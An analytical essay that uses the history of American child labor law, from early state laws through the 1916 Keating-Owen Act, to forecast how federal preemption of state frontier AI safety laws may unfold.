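# What the history of child labor law predicts for state AI safety laws

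## The comparison and the legal terms it uses

Child labor laws set the age at which children may start work, the hours they may work and the kinds of work they may do. In the United States, the states passed the first ones, which dealt with minimum ages, working hours and compulsory schooling (Traubert, 2026, University of Cincinnati Law Review). Congress passed national laws in 1916 and 1919, but the Supreme Court struck down both. A third, passed in 1938, survived. Since 2025 states have passed safety laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, while the White House and members of Congress have tried to override them. The reason for using the history of child labor law to forecast what will happen to these AI laws is that in both periods states began to regulate a national industry before Congress did.

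In 1916, North Carolina law let cotton mills hire children from the age of twelve. A mill in a state with a minimum age of fourteen sold the same cloth to the same buyers but could not hire twelve-year-olds, and its owner could tell the legislature that the state was losing business because of its stricter law. Congress tried to close the gap by banning interstate trade in goods from any factory that had employed a child under fourteen in the previous thirty days. A father with two sons at a Charlotte mill sued to block the act, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918).

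In 2026, California requires a company that trains large AI models to disclose how it manages the risk of a catastrophe. Most other states require nothing of the sort, so the company, too, can complain that one state's law puts it at a disadvantage. But a mill stood in one state and could escape a strict law by moving to another. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in an article for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, point out that a finished AI model is a set of files with no fixed location. The company can serve Californians from anywhere, and moving its offices does not take it out of the California market.

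State AI safety laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators usually define the term by computing power and revenue. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Such thresholds quickly become outdated. According to a projection in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, the cost of training at that scale could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would no longer have covered a model of that size.

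A frontier AI safety law typically requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that the frontier AI bills then pending in three states mainly required disclosure, though New York's would also have banned releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Child labor laws, by contrast, banned the employment itself.

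### Who may regulate

States pass both kinds of law under their police power, which is their general authority to make laws for health, safety, morals and welfare. The federal government has no such general authority, so Congress must base each law on a specific power in the Constitution. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), argues that most AI regulation falls comfortably within the states' authority, and that the absence of a federal law cannot by itself remove that authority.

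Congress regulates business mostly under the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that lets it regulate trade among the states. The clause's scope has varied greatly. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that it covered the shipment of goods but not their manufacture, which left the states to set the minimum age for mill workers. The Court later abandoned that reading. Farlow's *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*, an article on the Vanderbilt law school's site, treats it as clear that Congress may use the clause to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

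Courts also infer from the clause a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted. The rule mainly prevents states from protecting their own businesses by burdening those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits, but courts have struck down few laws on that ground alone.

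The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned in-state sales of pork from pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Out-of-state producers would bear most of the cost, but they conceded that the ban treated California farmers the same way, and the Court let it stand.

The pork law has the same design as one that the federal government's lawyers imagined in the 1918 case. They suggested that a state barring children under a certain age from its own mills might also bar goods made elsewhere by children under that age. They thought such a law would perhaps be valid but would not be enough, because the state's manufacturers could still lose customers to those goods in every other state and in the export trade.

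When Congress acts, federal law can displace state law. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The president cannot preempt state law just by announcing it. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, makes this its main objection to President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Without a statute that preempts those laws, the department's lawyers have to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

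### Floor, ceiling and moratorium

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring frontier developers to publish a safety plan thirty days before they release a new model. State A already requires sixty days, State B requires ten, and State C has no rule. What happens to the state laws depends on what else Congress puts in the law.

The federal law might also let states require more than thirty days, which would make thirty days a federal floor, or national minimum. State A would keep its sixty days, and developers would owe thirty in the other two states. The Clean Water Act works this way. According to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not looser ones.

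If Congress instead says that no state may require a longer wait, it has set a federal ceiling, a national rule that stops states from being stricter. State A's waiting period drops to thirty days, and State C, which had no rule, gains one.

Or Congress might set no rule of its own and only bar states from enforcing safety-plan laws for ten years. That is a moratorium, a federal ban on state laws for a set period. A moratorium can also come with a federal rule, and it then works like a ceiling that expires.

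| What Congress does | Days owed in State A | Days owed in State B | Days owed in State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Floor of 30 days | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Ceiling of 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that releases a model everywhere on the same day has to wait as long as the strictest state requires. Under the floor, State A's sixty days would in practice apply nationwide, while under the ceiling the wait is thirty days. Such a company gains nothing from a floor, however mild, and has good reason to accept a federal rule if a ceiling comes with it.

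Congress can add to a ceiling or a moratorium a savings clause, which is a provision that keeps certain state laws in force. For example, the invented act might say that it does not affect state whistleblower laws.

The federal law might also say nothing about state law, and then judges have to work out what Congress meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) classifies the ways they can find that a federal law overrides a state one. If State D ordered developers to keep their safety plans secret until release, no company could obey both governments, and the federal law would override the state's. State A's sixty-day rule is a harder case. A company can comply with both rules by waiting longer, but a judge might still find that Congress had chosen thirty days as a deliberate compromise and that the longer wait frustrated it. And if the thirty-day rule were part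 of a large federal licensing system for AI models, a judge might conclude that Congress had taken over the whole field and left no room for state rules. Courts sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently.

The moratorium is the least familiar of these devices. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no federal rule in their place, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, calls its breadth unprecedented. The closest comparison he finds is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services while loosening the federal rules on them. But that act left most state aviation law in place,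 including rules on airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage.

It is unclear whether Congress can simply forbid states to legislate. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent as requiring any such ban to come with federal regulation of private conduct, while Farlow sees no obstacle. The disagreement matters only for a moratorium that puts nothing in place of the state laws, because a floor or a ceiling already includes a federal rule for companies.

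### History in the AI debate

Both sides of the argument over preemption cite history, though seldom the history of child labor. Supporters of a national override go back furthest, to the Articles of Confederation, the national charter that the Constitution replaced. The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), an opinion piece in favor of the 2025 moratorium, begins with James Madison's despair at the states' conflicting trade policies under the Articles. Frazier and Thierer use the same episode and warn of an "Algorithmic Articles of Confederation".

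Frazier and Thierer also reject comparisons with farm and factory goods. They argue that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else, but no laboratory can afford to train a model to two standards. If they are right, cotton cloth is also a poor comparison for AI. Their argument is strongest against laws that dictate how a model must behave. It is much weaker against a law that requires a developer to publish a plan, because the developer can do that without retraining a model.

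Other writers have used the history of regulated technologies to argue for a middle course. Fu and Phillips-Robins look at car emissions, food labels, genetically modified food, nuclear power and aviation. They find that Congress usually steps in when an industry fears many state rules more than a single federal one, and that it usually supplies a federal rule when it displaces state rules. Car makers opposed California's first emission limits and began asking for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits and let California alone seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from such cases that Congress should take limited steps on the development of AI models and leave most uses of AI to the states for now. Bullock reaches a similar view from the history of airlines and electricity, where the division of federal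 and state authority took decades to settle. He wants Congress to preempt narrow kinds of state law, and only where it has put a federal policy in their place.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* argues for central, expert oversight, drawing much of its evidence from steamboats. An 1838 act let each local inspector decide what counted as safe, and boilers kept exploding. The problem was resolved only after Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

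Defenders of state law rely on a broader pattern. The Harvard Law Review essay lists consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial services as fields where states acted first and Congress sometimes standardized the rules later. In Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026), J.B. Branch includes labor laws in a similar list but doesn't single out child labor. Robohub's *We need to pass legislation on artificial intelligence early and often* (2014), a repost of a Slate article, is a rare piece that mentions child labor laws explicitly. It groups them with minimum wage and workplace safety laws as legislation that helped ordinary Americans share in the gains of industrialization.

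Most of these precedents concern conflicting rules for a product or a technology. The AI debate has very few precedents like child labor, where the main complaint was that states held back from regulating because they feared losing business to their neighbors.

### Three questions to test

**Will Washington set a national rule, and will it be a floor or a ceiling?** Reformers in 1916 wanted a national child labor law because they thought many state laws were too weak. Many people who want a national AI law today think the state laws are too numerous or too strict. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026). Weinberg objects in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*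 that the bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The child labor comparison could therefore correctly predict a national law but be wrong about whether it will be a floor or a ceiling.

**Do states undercut each other?** A race to the bottom happens when states weaken or withhold rules for fear of losing business to laxer states. In 1918 the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this had already happened with child labor. They argued that legislatures had repealed good laws and defeated or postponed others because manufacturers said they could not compete. The lawyers doubted that child labor was cheaper, but they thought the manufacturers' belief that it was had been enough to weaken the laws. A test for a race to the bottom in AI therefore has to examine what legislators did and feared, as well as where companies went. A strict state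 could also raise standards elsewhere. Branch argues that large technology companies build to the strictest big state's standard and sell the result nationally, as many did after California passed its privacy law.

In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal child labor law, partly to protect the states' police power. The lawsuits over AI challenge state laws. Companies can invoke the dormant Commerce Clause and, because many of these laws require them to publish something, the First Amendment's protection of speech. Judges in the child labor cases had to decide how far Congress could intrude on the states, not how far a state could burden a national industry.

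## State child labor laws and competition between states, 1813–1912

### From schooling rules to minimum ages

The earliest American laws on factory children allowed them to keep working. Connecticut's law of 1813 required mill owners to have the children they employed taught reading, writing and arithmetic, but set no minimum age or limit on hours. Lingwall (2014), in *An Economic History of Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws*, traces it to colonial apprenticeship laws, which made masters responsible for teaching their apprentices to read. Connecticut extended that duty to the mills. The law's promoter, David Humphreys, ran a woolen mill with a school attached and saw no conflict between employing children and educating them.

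In 1836 Massachusetts went further and barred factories from employing children under fifteen who had not spent at least three months of the previous year in school. Five more states passed similar laws by 1848. In 1842 Massachusetts capped the working day at ten hours for children under twelve, and Connecticut did the same for those under fourteen. By the end of the decade every New England state had some kind of child labor law (Schuman 2017, *History of child labor in the United States*). Many of these laws let younger children work if their parents consented, and some allowed longer hours if the extra work was voluntary. Schuman concludes that the laws had little effect on child labor.

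Opponents said child labor laws interfered with parents' right to bring up their children as they pleased. Horace Mann, the Massachusetts education reformer, answered in 1847 that people who employ other men's children for profit "cannot intrench themselves behind the sacredness of parental rights". His answer held for factories but not for farms, where children mostly worked for their own parents, and the state laws of the next sixty years dealt mainly with factories and mines.

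States adopted minimum working ages slowly. In 1874 a fire at the Granite Mill in Fall River, Massachusetts, killed at least twenty people, most of them girls and some as young as five. Most newspapers called for safer mills, and few asked why the children were there. Between 1885 and 1889 ten states set minimum ages and six set maximum hours for children. In a 2005 encyclopedia article, the economic historian Robert Whaples counts 24 states with a minimum age for factory work by 1900. The limit was around fourteen in the Northeast and the upper Midwest, while most of the South had none.

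### The reform campaign in the South

By then the South had a large cotton industry of its own. In 1900 about 100,000 people worked in southern textile mills, and according to an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 25,000 of them were under sixteen. Nine in ten of the children in southern factories worked in Alabama, Georgia or the Carolinas.

Edgar Gardner Murphy, a southern clergyman, founded the National Child Labor Committee (NCLC) in 1904. He thought a federal law would be a mistake because conditions varied so much between states, and he wanted a national body to help reformers win good laws one state at a time. The NCLC therefore wrote a model bill from the best parts of existing state laws. It set a minimum age of fourteen in factories and sixteen in mines, limited the working day to eight hours, required proof of age and banned night work.

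Neal Anderson, a minister in Montgomery, Alabama, surveyed the southern laws at the first annual meeting of the National Child Labor Committee in 1905. The laws of the four textile states fell far short of the model. Louisiana, which Anderson judged to have the strictest factory law in the region, is shown for comparison.

| State, 1905 | Minimum age in factories | Longest legal week | Night work | Who enforced the law |
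|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 12, or 10 for orphans and children of some needy parents | 66 hours at ages 13 to 16 | Banned under 13 | Nobody |
| Georgia | None | No limit | Allowed | No age law to enforce |
| North Carolina | 12 | 66 hours under 18 | Allowed | Nobody |
| South Carolina | 12 from May 1905, with exceptions for orphans and children of some needy parents | None listed | Banned under 12 | Nobody |
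| Louisiana | 14 for girls, 12 for boys | 60 hours under 18 | Allowed | Local police |

Louisiana had only two textile factories in 1900, so its law cost local employers almost nothing.

The first big test came in North Carolina in 1905, when reformers proposed to raise the minimum working age from twelve to fourteen for girls and for children who could not read and write, and to ban night work for children under fourteen. School principals would issue age certificates in place of parents, and the state labor commissioner would inspect factories. Many of the state's elected leaders supported the bill. But about three-quarters of North Carolina's spinners were under fourteen, and the president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association declared that a minimum age of fourteen would close every mill in the state. The bill died in the legislature's Committee on Manufactures, and Schuman reports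 that it received no votes. Anderson left the hearing convinced that the mill owners objected less to any particular age limit than to rules that would make the limits effective.

The reformers made some gains over the next few years. Alabama ended the exemptions that had let ten-year-olds work, and South Carolina introduced factory inspection. Some southern legislatures apparently acted to head off a federal law. Still, by 1910 only four southern states and the District of Columbia had a minimum age of fourteen.

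In 1912 every state had a child labor law, but only four had enacted the National Child Labor Committee's 1904 standards, and none had adopted the tougher model law the committee issued in 1910. Eight states still allowed children under fourteen to do industrial work.

### The argument from competition

Reformers blamed this slow progress on the states' fear of losing business to neighbors with weaker laws. Albert Beveridge, a Republican senator from Indiana, made this argument in 1906 when he proposed to ban interstate trade in goods made by children under fourteen. Even if a dozen states enforced good laws, he said, "the business man in the good state would be at a disadvantage" against a competitor in a bad one.

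The glass industry was a standard example. Ohio barred boys under sixteen from glass factories, but neighboring West Virginia and Pennsylvania did not. Ohio manufacturers therefore had to pay older workers more for work that boys did in those states, which gave them a motive to break the law secretly. Children near the border could also cross the state line to work a shift, so a strict law did not protect all the children of the state that passed it.

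Beveridge also pointed out that twelve-year-olds in Pennsylvania were nearly five times as likely to work as those in New York or Ohio. The gap shows how unequal the protection was, but it doesn't show that businesses were choosing states for their child labor laws, because Pennsylvania had a huge coal industry and a coal mine cannot move to another state in search of younger workers.

The American Federation of Labor believed that it could not raise the wages of southern mill workers as long as children were available to do the work. Southern mill owners called the National Child Labor Committee (NCLC) a northern organization bent on ruining the South, although only a small part of its money came from northern donors.

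A mill owner might fear a stricter law because men earned more than children. Schuman reports that a man in the textile industry earned $6 to $7 a week and a child earned $2. If a mill employed 50 children and a new law forced the owner to replace each of them with a man, the mill would pay $200 to $250 more in wages each week, or $10,400 to $13,000 more a year. A mill in a neighboring state without the law could sell the same yarn at the same price without paying the extra wages.

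But that estimate is close to the worst case, because it assumes that the owner hires men and that a man does no more work than a child. According to Durham County Library's *Boy in Cotton Mill*, one North Carolina company paid men an average of $6.50 a week in 1904, women $4.46 and children $2.60. Replacing 50 children with women would have cost an extra $93 a week, less than half the extra cost of replacing them with men. Wherever a man on $6 could do the work of three children on $2 each, the law would have cost the owner nothing.

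Some manufacturers found that giving up child labor cost them nothing. A Connecticut employer told an NCLC convention that after removing 400 child workers from his factories, wages rose a little, but higher productivity and fewer accidents more than made up for it. In a 1906 survey, 63 percent of employers thought children were of no value to their industry, and only 20 percent said they wanted to employ them.

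Southern mill owners disagreed. Lewis Parker, who owned mills in South Carolina, argued that men straight from the farm were too slow and stiff-fingered to learn mill work, and that their children became the skilled workers. He said he had seen twelve-year-olds earn one and a half times as much as their fathers. Parker was defending his own business, and such cases cannot have been typical if the average man earned two and a half times what the average child did. Still, a mill could not quickly replace its spinning room workers if most of them were under fourteen. The cost of a strict law fell heavily on a few employers, who had strong reason to lobby, while most employers in the 1906 survey had little at stake.

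Mill and factory owners generally opposed child labor laws, whatever they thought of child labor. One employer in Raleigh said that mills should avoid hiring children under twelve or thirteen if possible, but that the state should not interfere because "this is a free country for all".

### Did mills move, and did legislatures hold back?

Alabama is the best-documented case. In 1887 the state limited children's factory work to eight hours a day and set a minimum age of fourteen, putting it far ahead of its neighbors. The legislature then exempted two counties where textile mills had been built. In December 1894 it repealed the law to secure a factory from one of New England's largest textile companies, according to Bunk's *Child Labor In America Is Back In A Big Way*, an essay on a history website. The investors took the repeal as proof that "we had less to fear here from hostile legislation".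 Anderson names the company as the Dwight mills of Chicopee, Massachusetts, and adds that the press, the churches and civic groups had failed to bring the old law back.

Alabama's repeal of its 1887 child labor law is a clear example of a race to the bottom, because the legislature gave up the law to win a particular employer, the Dwight Manufacturing Company. It is much less clear that the law would have kept the company away. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Dwight Manufacturing Company* says that the firm's treasurer chose the site for its coal, cotton and abundant cheap labor, and does not mention the repeal. The company opened the Alabama mill as a southern branch and kept its headquarters in Boston. The law was also weak, and Bunk describes it as unenforceable.

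The effect of child labor laws is hard to separate from the South's other attractions. Southern boosters advertised low wages, the absence of unions and the lack of labor laws together, and an editor in Lynchburg, Virginia, wrote in 1895 that northern mills were coming "to get away from the meddlesome and restrictive laws" at home. One study found that Alabama mills with northern owners employed twice as many children as the others. Northern companies could have come for child labor, or they could just have built bigger mills. Dwight's was the largest in the state when it opened.

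National data give little sign that industry left states that regulated labor. Allen, Fishback and Holmes (2025), in *The impact of progressive era labor regulations on annual earnings and employment*, compared manufacturing in 48 states in 1904, 1909, 1914 and 1919. When a state tightened its labor laws, its factory employment tended to rise and its factory workers' annual earnings tended to fall. If employers had been leaving for laxer states, employment should have fallen. Allen, Fishback and Holmes think the main effect of the laws was to improve factory jobs, so that more people wanted them. But their index covers labor laws of every kind, so it cannot show that child labor laws in particular did no harm to cotton mills.

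The evidence that legislatures held back is stronger, but it comes mainly from the South. The four states with the most children in their mills had the fewest restrictions in the country. The pattern had been the reverse in the North, where Lingwall found that the four states with the largest share of people in cotton textiles in 1840 had all passed factory schooling laws by 1846. Later in the century, outside the West, states with more manufacturing workers were quicker to adopt a minimum age. If fear of losing industry had been decisive everywhere, the states with the most industry should have been the slowest to act.

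Timing is one likely reason for the difference. New England legislated in the 1830s and 1840s, when hardly anyone in the South worked in cotton mills and New England's mills faced little southern competition. Northern mills were also becoming less dependent on children. In 1820 children aged fifteen and under made up half the workforce of the larger cotton mills in the Northeast, but their share of industrial jobs began to fall as early as 1840. The southern states had to decide whether to restrict child labor while they were trying to attract an industry that still relied on it.

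Competition with other states was only one of the pressures on southern legislators. Many mill families depended on their children's wages. Mill operators in South Carolina sent the legislature a petition against reform with 3,000 workers' signatures, 100 of them from children who could only mark an X. The North Carolina owners who threatened to close their mills in 1905 were powerful enough in their own state to defeat a bill even without competition from South Carolina.

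Seventeen more states adopted a minimum age between 1900 and 1910, bringing Whaples's count to 41, so the country as a whole was not racing to weaken its laws. Alabama is the only clear case of a state repealing a law for a particular employer, and even it passed a new, weaker law in 1903. Where competition had an effect, it mostly kept minimum ages low and left laws without anyone to enforce them.

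### Weak enforcement

The courts allowed states to restrict child labor. In *Sturges and Burn v. Beauchamp* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that barred children under sixteen from dangerous work. Arthur Beauchamp, who was under sixteen, was injured while working on the company's sheet metal stamping press, and he sued. The company argued that he had lied about his age and that the law interfered with its freedom to make contracts. The Court held that a state could ban such work to protect the young, and could make employers bear the risk of getting a child's age wrong.

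Few states put that much responsibility on employers. In most of the South, a parent's sworn statement was enough proof of age, and Kentucky and Tennessee did not require even that if the employer claimed to know the child's age. Anderson visited two Alabama mills in 1905 without revealing his interest in the subject. In one, he saw at least twenty children who were plainly under the legal age of twelve, and all but one told him they were "over twelve".

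Parents in the North could buy false age papers too. Camella Teoli, who worked at a woolen mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, told a congressional committee in 1912 that a man had come to her home and offered to sell her father a document for $4 that gave her age as fourteen. Two weeks after she started work, a machine caught her hair and tore off part of her scalp. She spent seven months in the hospital. The authorities arrested her father for falsifying her age, but the mill probably escaped liability because she was working there illegally.

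Most states could not check a child's age. *Selections and Abstracts* (1913) argued that child labor laws were worthless without birth certificates, and counted only eight states that registered births adequately. States also had few inspectors. In 1910, Maine had one factory inspector for the whole state, and reformers in North Carolina reported that they had no way to enforce the state's law. Federal investigators found employers openly breaking the age limits in every state they visited.

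Some judges and voters preferred weak enforcement. A judge in Brooklyn dismissed a case over children's working hours and told the inspector to "wink" at such violations during the Christmas season. Weak enforcement had the same effect on honest employers as a lax neighboring state. Schuman notes that even reputable firms felt they had to break the law to keep up with competitors who already did.

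Illinois enforced its law more seriously. From 1903 its factory inspectors worked with truant officers, and as a result children reliably stayed in school until they turned fourteen. Within a month of that birthday, 20 percent of them had gone to work, and another 20 percent did so within four months.

### What the laws achieved

According to Whaples, the share of boys aged ten to fifteen in the labor force fell from 32.5 percent in 1880 to 6.4 percent in 1930, and the share of girls fell from 12.2 to 2.9 percent. Economic historians disagree about how much of this decline state laws caused, since wages, schooling and factory machinery were changing at the same time.

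*State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling 1999) compares thirteen-year-olds with fourteen-year-olds to separate the effect of the laws from the effects of other changes. The two groups were alike in most other respects, but a minimum age of fourteen barred only the younger one from working. Using the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, Moehling compared the two ages in states with and without such a law, before and after the laws took effect.

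Invented figures can illustrate the method. Suppose that in states that adopt the limit, the share of thirteen-year-olds who work falls from 20 to 12 percent and the share of fourteen-year-olds from 30 to 24 percent. The share falls two percentage points more for the younger group, which looks like an effect of the law. Suppose also that in states without a limit, the share falls from 18 to 11 percent for thirteen-year-olds and from 28 to 23 percent for fourteen-year-olds. The gap is again two points, although no law applied to the younger group, so the estimated effect of the law is zero.

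Moehling found that work by thirteen-year-olds declined in states that set the limit at fourteen, but it also declined among thirteen-year-olds whom no limit covered. Moehling concluded that the laws had contributed little to the long-run fall in child labor. Whaples suggests that states may have passed them when child labor was already disappearing, which would make the laws largely symbolic. That would also explain why many northern legislatures were not afraid of losing business, since a child labor law costs employers little once they no longer want to hire children.

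In 1999 the economist Kaushik Basu argued that Moehling had shown only that the states failed to enforce their laws, not what an enforced law could do. *Papers, please!* (Fagernäs 2014) provides good evidence for this view. It uses the censuses of 1910 to 1930 to compare children born in states that registered births with children born in states that did not. Minimum-age laws cut underage employment twice as much where a birth certificate could prove a child's age.

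The census found 18 percent of children aged ten to fifteen at work in both 1890 and 1910, so on the official figures most of the decline came after Moehling's data end. The decline may have begun earlier, since Whaples reports research indicating that the census was wrong to show a rise in child labor between 1880 and 1900. Studies of the later period do tend to find that the laws worked. *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members* (Manacorda, 2003) used the 1920 census to compare children of different ages in states with different age limits, and Manacorda later published the finding that the laws reduced child employment.

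Lingwall points out that this method assumes the pattern of work by age would have been the same in every state without the laws. Lingwall instead followed states from 1880 to 1920 and found that any reduction in child employment from minimum-age laws was too small to distinguish from zero. Compulsory schooling laws had a clearer effect on child employment between 1910 and 1920. In the earlier decades, some families responded to those laws by sending other children out to work when one had to attend school.

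The effect varied by industry and place. Brown, Christiansen and Philips (1992) studied fruit and vegetable canneries between 1880 and 1920 and credited the laws with part of the fall in child labor there, but found that economic changes had a larger effect. *Regulating Child Labor* (Russo and Feigenbaum, 2020) is the strongest challenge to Moehling. It uses complete census records from 1880 to 1930, whereas earlier researchers used samples. It finds that child labor and compulsory schooling laws had large effects, especially in the biggest cities, among immigrants' children and in families whose parents worked in manufacturing and textiles. The results were mixed for rural children, both white and Black.

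On balance, this evidence favors Basu. The laws made a real difference for children who worked in city factories and whose ages officials could establish, and a larger one after 1910 than before. But they could explain only part of the national decline in child labor, because about two-thirds of working boys in 1900 worked in agriculture, which the factory laws did not cover.

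## The first federal child labor law and why the Supreme Court struck it down, 1906–1918

### Reformers turn to Congress

Reformers who wanted a federal child labor law first had to find a power in the Constitution to support it. Albert Beveridge believed that the Supreme Court had recognized one in *Champion v. Ames* (1903), the Lottery Case, when it voted five to four to uphold a ban on shipping lottery tickets between states. Congress had passed the ban to suppress lotteries. Beveridge reasoned that if Congress could keep lottery tickets out of interstate trade, it could also keep out the products of child labor. His 1906 bill proposed to ban interstate shipment of anything that children under fourteen had mined or manufactured.

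Another senator asked whether, by that reasoning, Congress could also ban shipments of cotton that children had picked. Beveridge said that it could, and that it could also ban shipments of cotton picked by a redheaded girl. His answer confirmed his opponents' fear that Congress could use the Commerce Clause to control any work whose products crossed a state line.

Charles Neill, the federal commissioner of labor, argued in his *Memo. on child labor* for passing either Beveridge's bill or one by Senator Henry Cabot Lodge. About two-thirds of the states and territories already regulated child labor, but Neill thought the wide differences among their laws made competition between states unfair. The chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers called the campaign for a federal law a "labor union plot" that would keep boys from learning good industrial habits.

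The bill also split the NCLC. Its founder, Edgar Gardner Murphy, had always wanted the states to regulate child labor, and other members doubted that the bill was constitutional. According to Schuman, the committee agreed to support Beveridge while continuing its state campaigns. Murphy resigned over the decision, and in 1907 the committee dropped its support.

President Theodore Roosevelt sympathized with the reformers' aim but thought Congress lacked the power to achieve it. In 1903 the labor organizer Mary Harris "Mother" Jones led some 200 young mill workers from Pennsylvania to Roosevelt's summer home at Oyster Bay, New York. Roosevelt refused to see them, and an assistant replied that "the states alone have the power to deal with this subject". In March 1908 Roosevelt told Congress that the whole nation should prohibit child labor but that each state must settle the question in its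 own way. Instead of Beveridge's bill he asked for a federal study of working women and children, for which Congress eventually authorized $300,000.

Woodrow Wilson's objection was more fundamental. In 1908, four years before he was elected president, he wrote that if Congress could use the commerce power to regulate labor in factories, it could use it to control "every particular of industrial organization and action of the country". He still held this view in February 1914, when the leaders of the NCLC met him. They had returned to the idea of a federal law after years of slow progress in the states, and they had a new bill ready. Wilson told them that it was unconstitutional but promised not to speak against it.

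### Wilson changes sides

Two Democrats, Representative A. Mitchell Palmer of Pennsylvania and Senator Robert Owen of Oklahoma, sponsored the new bill. The House passed it 233 to 43. Only the delegations of North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Mississippi opposed it. Senator Lee Overman of North Carolina then used a procedural objection to keep it from coming up in the Senate before the session ended.

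Much of the opposition came from David Clark, who edited the *Southern Textile Bulletin*, a North Carolina trade paper, and had organized a lobby called the Executive Committee of Southern Cotton Manufacturers. He claimed that mill work had never harmed a child's health and that the bill was a northern plot to control the South.

Owen reintroduced the bill in 1916 with a new House sponsor, Edward Keating of Colorado. Much of the House debate on February 2 was about the role of the states rather than about children (Congressional Record, 1916). Fred Blackmon of Alabama, who said he had introduced his state's first child labor bill as a state senator, opposed Keating's bill because he thought Alabama could manage its own affairs. Frank Clark of Florida proposed exempting every state that already had a child labor law. Every state had one, so the amendment would have left the act with nothing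 to regulate, and the House rejected it.

The Supreme Court had recently held that a man digging coal was not engaged in interstate commerce, and James Britt of North Carolina asked why a worker making a yard of cloth should be any different. The law would eventually fail on this question. Horace Towner of Iowa answered that legislators should pass a law the people needed unless the Constitution clearly forbade it, and leave doubtful cases to the courts. George O'Shaunessy of Rhode Island was more candid about the aim. His state already had a good law, and he wanted Congress to "equalize conditions" so that Rhode Island's manufacturers could compete on fair terms.

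The House passed the bill by 337 votes to 46. (Schuman gives 343 votes in favor, but the roll call in the Congressional Record has 337.) Nearly all the opponents came from the South, including all ten members from North Carolina, one of whom was Claude Kitchin, the Democratic majority leader.

The bill faced more resistance in the Senate. Alexander McKelway of the NCLC, an old friend of Wilson's, warned him that the Republicans would support the bill and that opposing it would hand them a popular issue in an election year. The Republican candidate for president, Charles Evans Hughes, had just left the Supreme Court. If a former justice endorsed the bill, Wilson could hardly keep telling voters that it was unconstitutional. Schuman reports that Wilson told Democratic senators he would accept renomination only if they promised to pass the bill that session. The Senate passed it 52 to 12, with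 ten southern Democrats and the two Pennsylvania Republicans voting against it. Wilson signed it on September 1, 1916, and the next day, accepting his party's nomination, he claimed credit for "the emancipation of the children of the nation".

Wilson plainly backed the bill for electoral reasons, but the legal case for it had also grown stronger since 1908. In 1911 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal ban on shipping impure food, and in 1913 it unanimously upheld one on transporting women for prostitution. A careful lawyer could believe in 1916 that the Court would accept the child labor law, though Wilson had shown little sign of believing it.

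### What the Keating-Owen Act did

The act set a minimum age of sixteen for work in mines and quarries. In mills, canneries, workshops and factories the minimum was fourteen, and children aged fourteen and fifteen could work no more than eight hours a day and six days a week, and never between seven in the evening and six in the morning.

The law barred a producer, manufacturer or dealer from shipping goods to another state or abroad if children had been employed in violation of those limits where the goods were produced, at any time in the thirty days before the goods left. It regulated shipment because its drafters doubted that Congress could forbid employing children directly. A mill that sold all its cloth within its own state could still employ children of any age that state law allowed.

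The thirty-day rule applied to everything a factory shipped to other states. If a mill dismissed its last thirteen-year-old on June 1, it could not legally ship cloth to another state on June 20, even if adults had woven all of it after the child left. By mid-July it could legally ship cloth that the child had helped to make. Inspectors could not tell how old a spinner was by looking at the cloth, but under this rule they only had to find out whom the mill had employed in the past month.

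Congress tried to avoid the weak enforcement that had undermined the state laws. The House bill gave the secretary of labor the right to enter and inspect factories and mines at any time. William Sears of Florida wanted to leave the job to federal marshals, who were already on the payroll. The House turned him down after John Fitzgerald of New York argued that the law would work only if the government employed people specifically to look for violations. Congress made one concession to employers. Once a court had convicted a company over one shipment, the government could not prosecute it for any others it had made before the case began.

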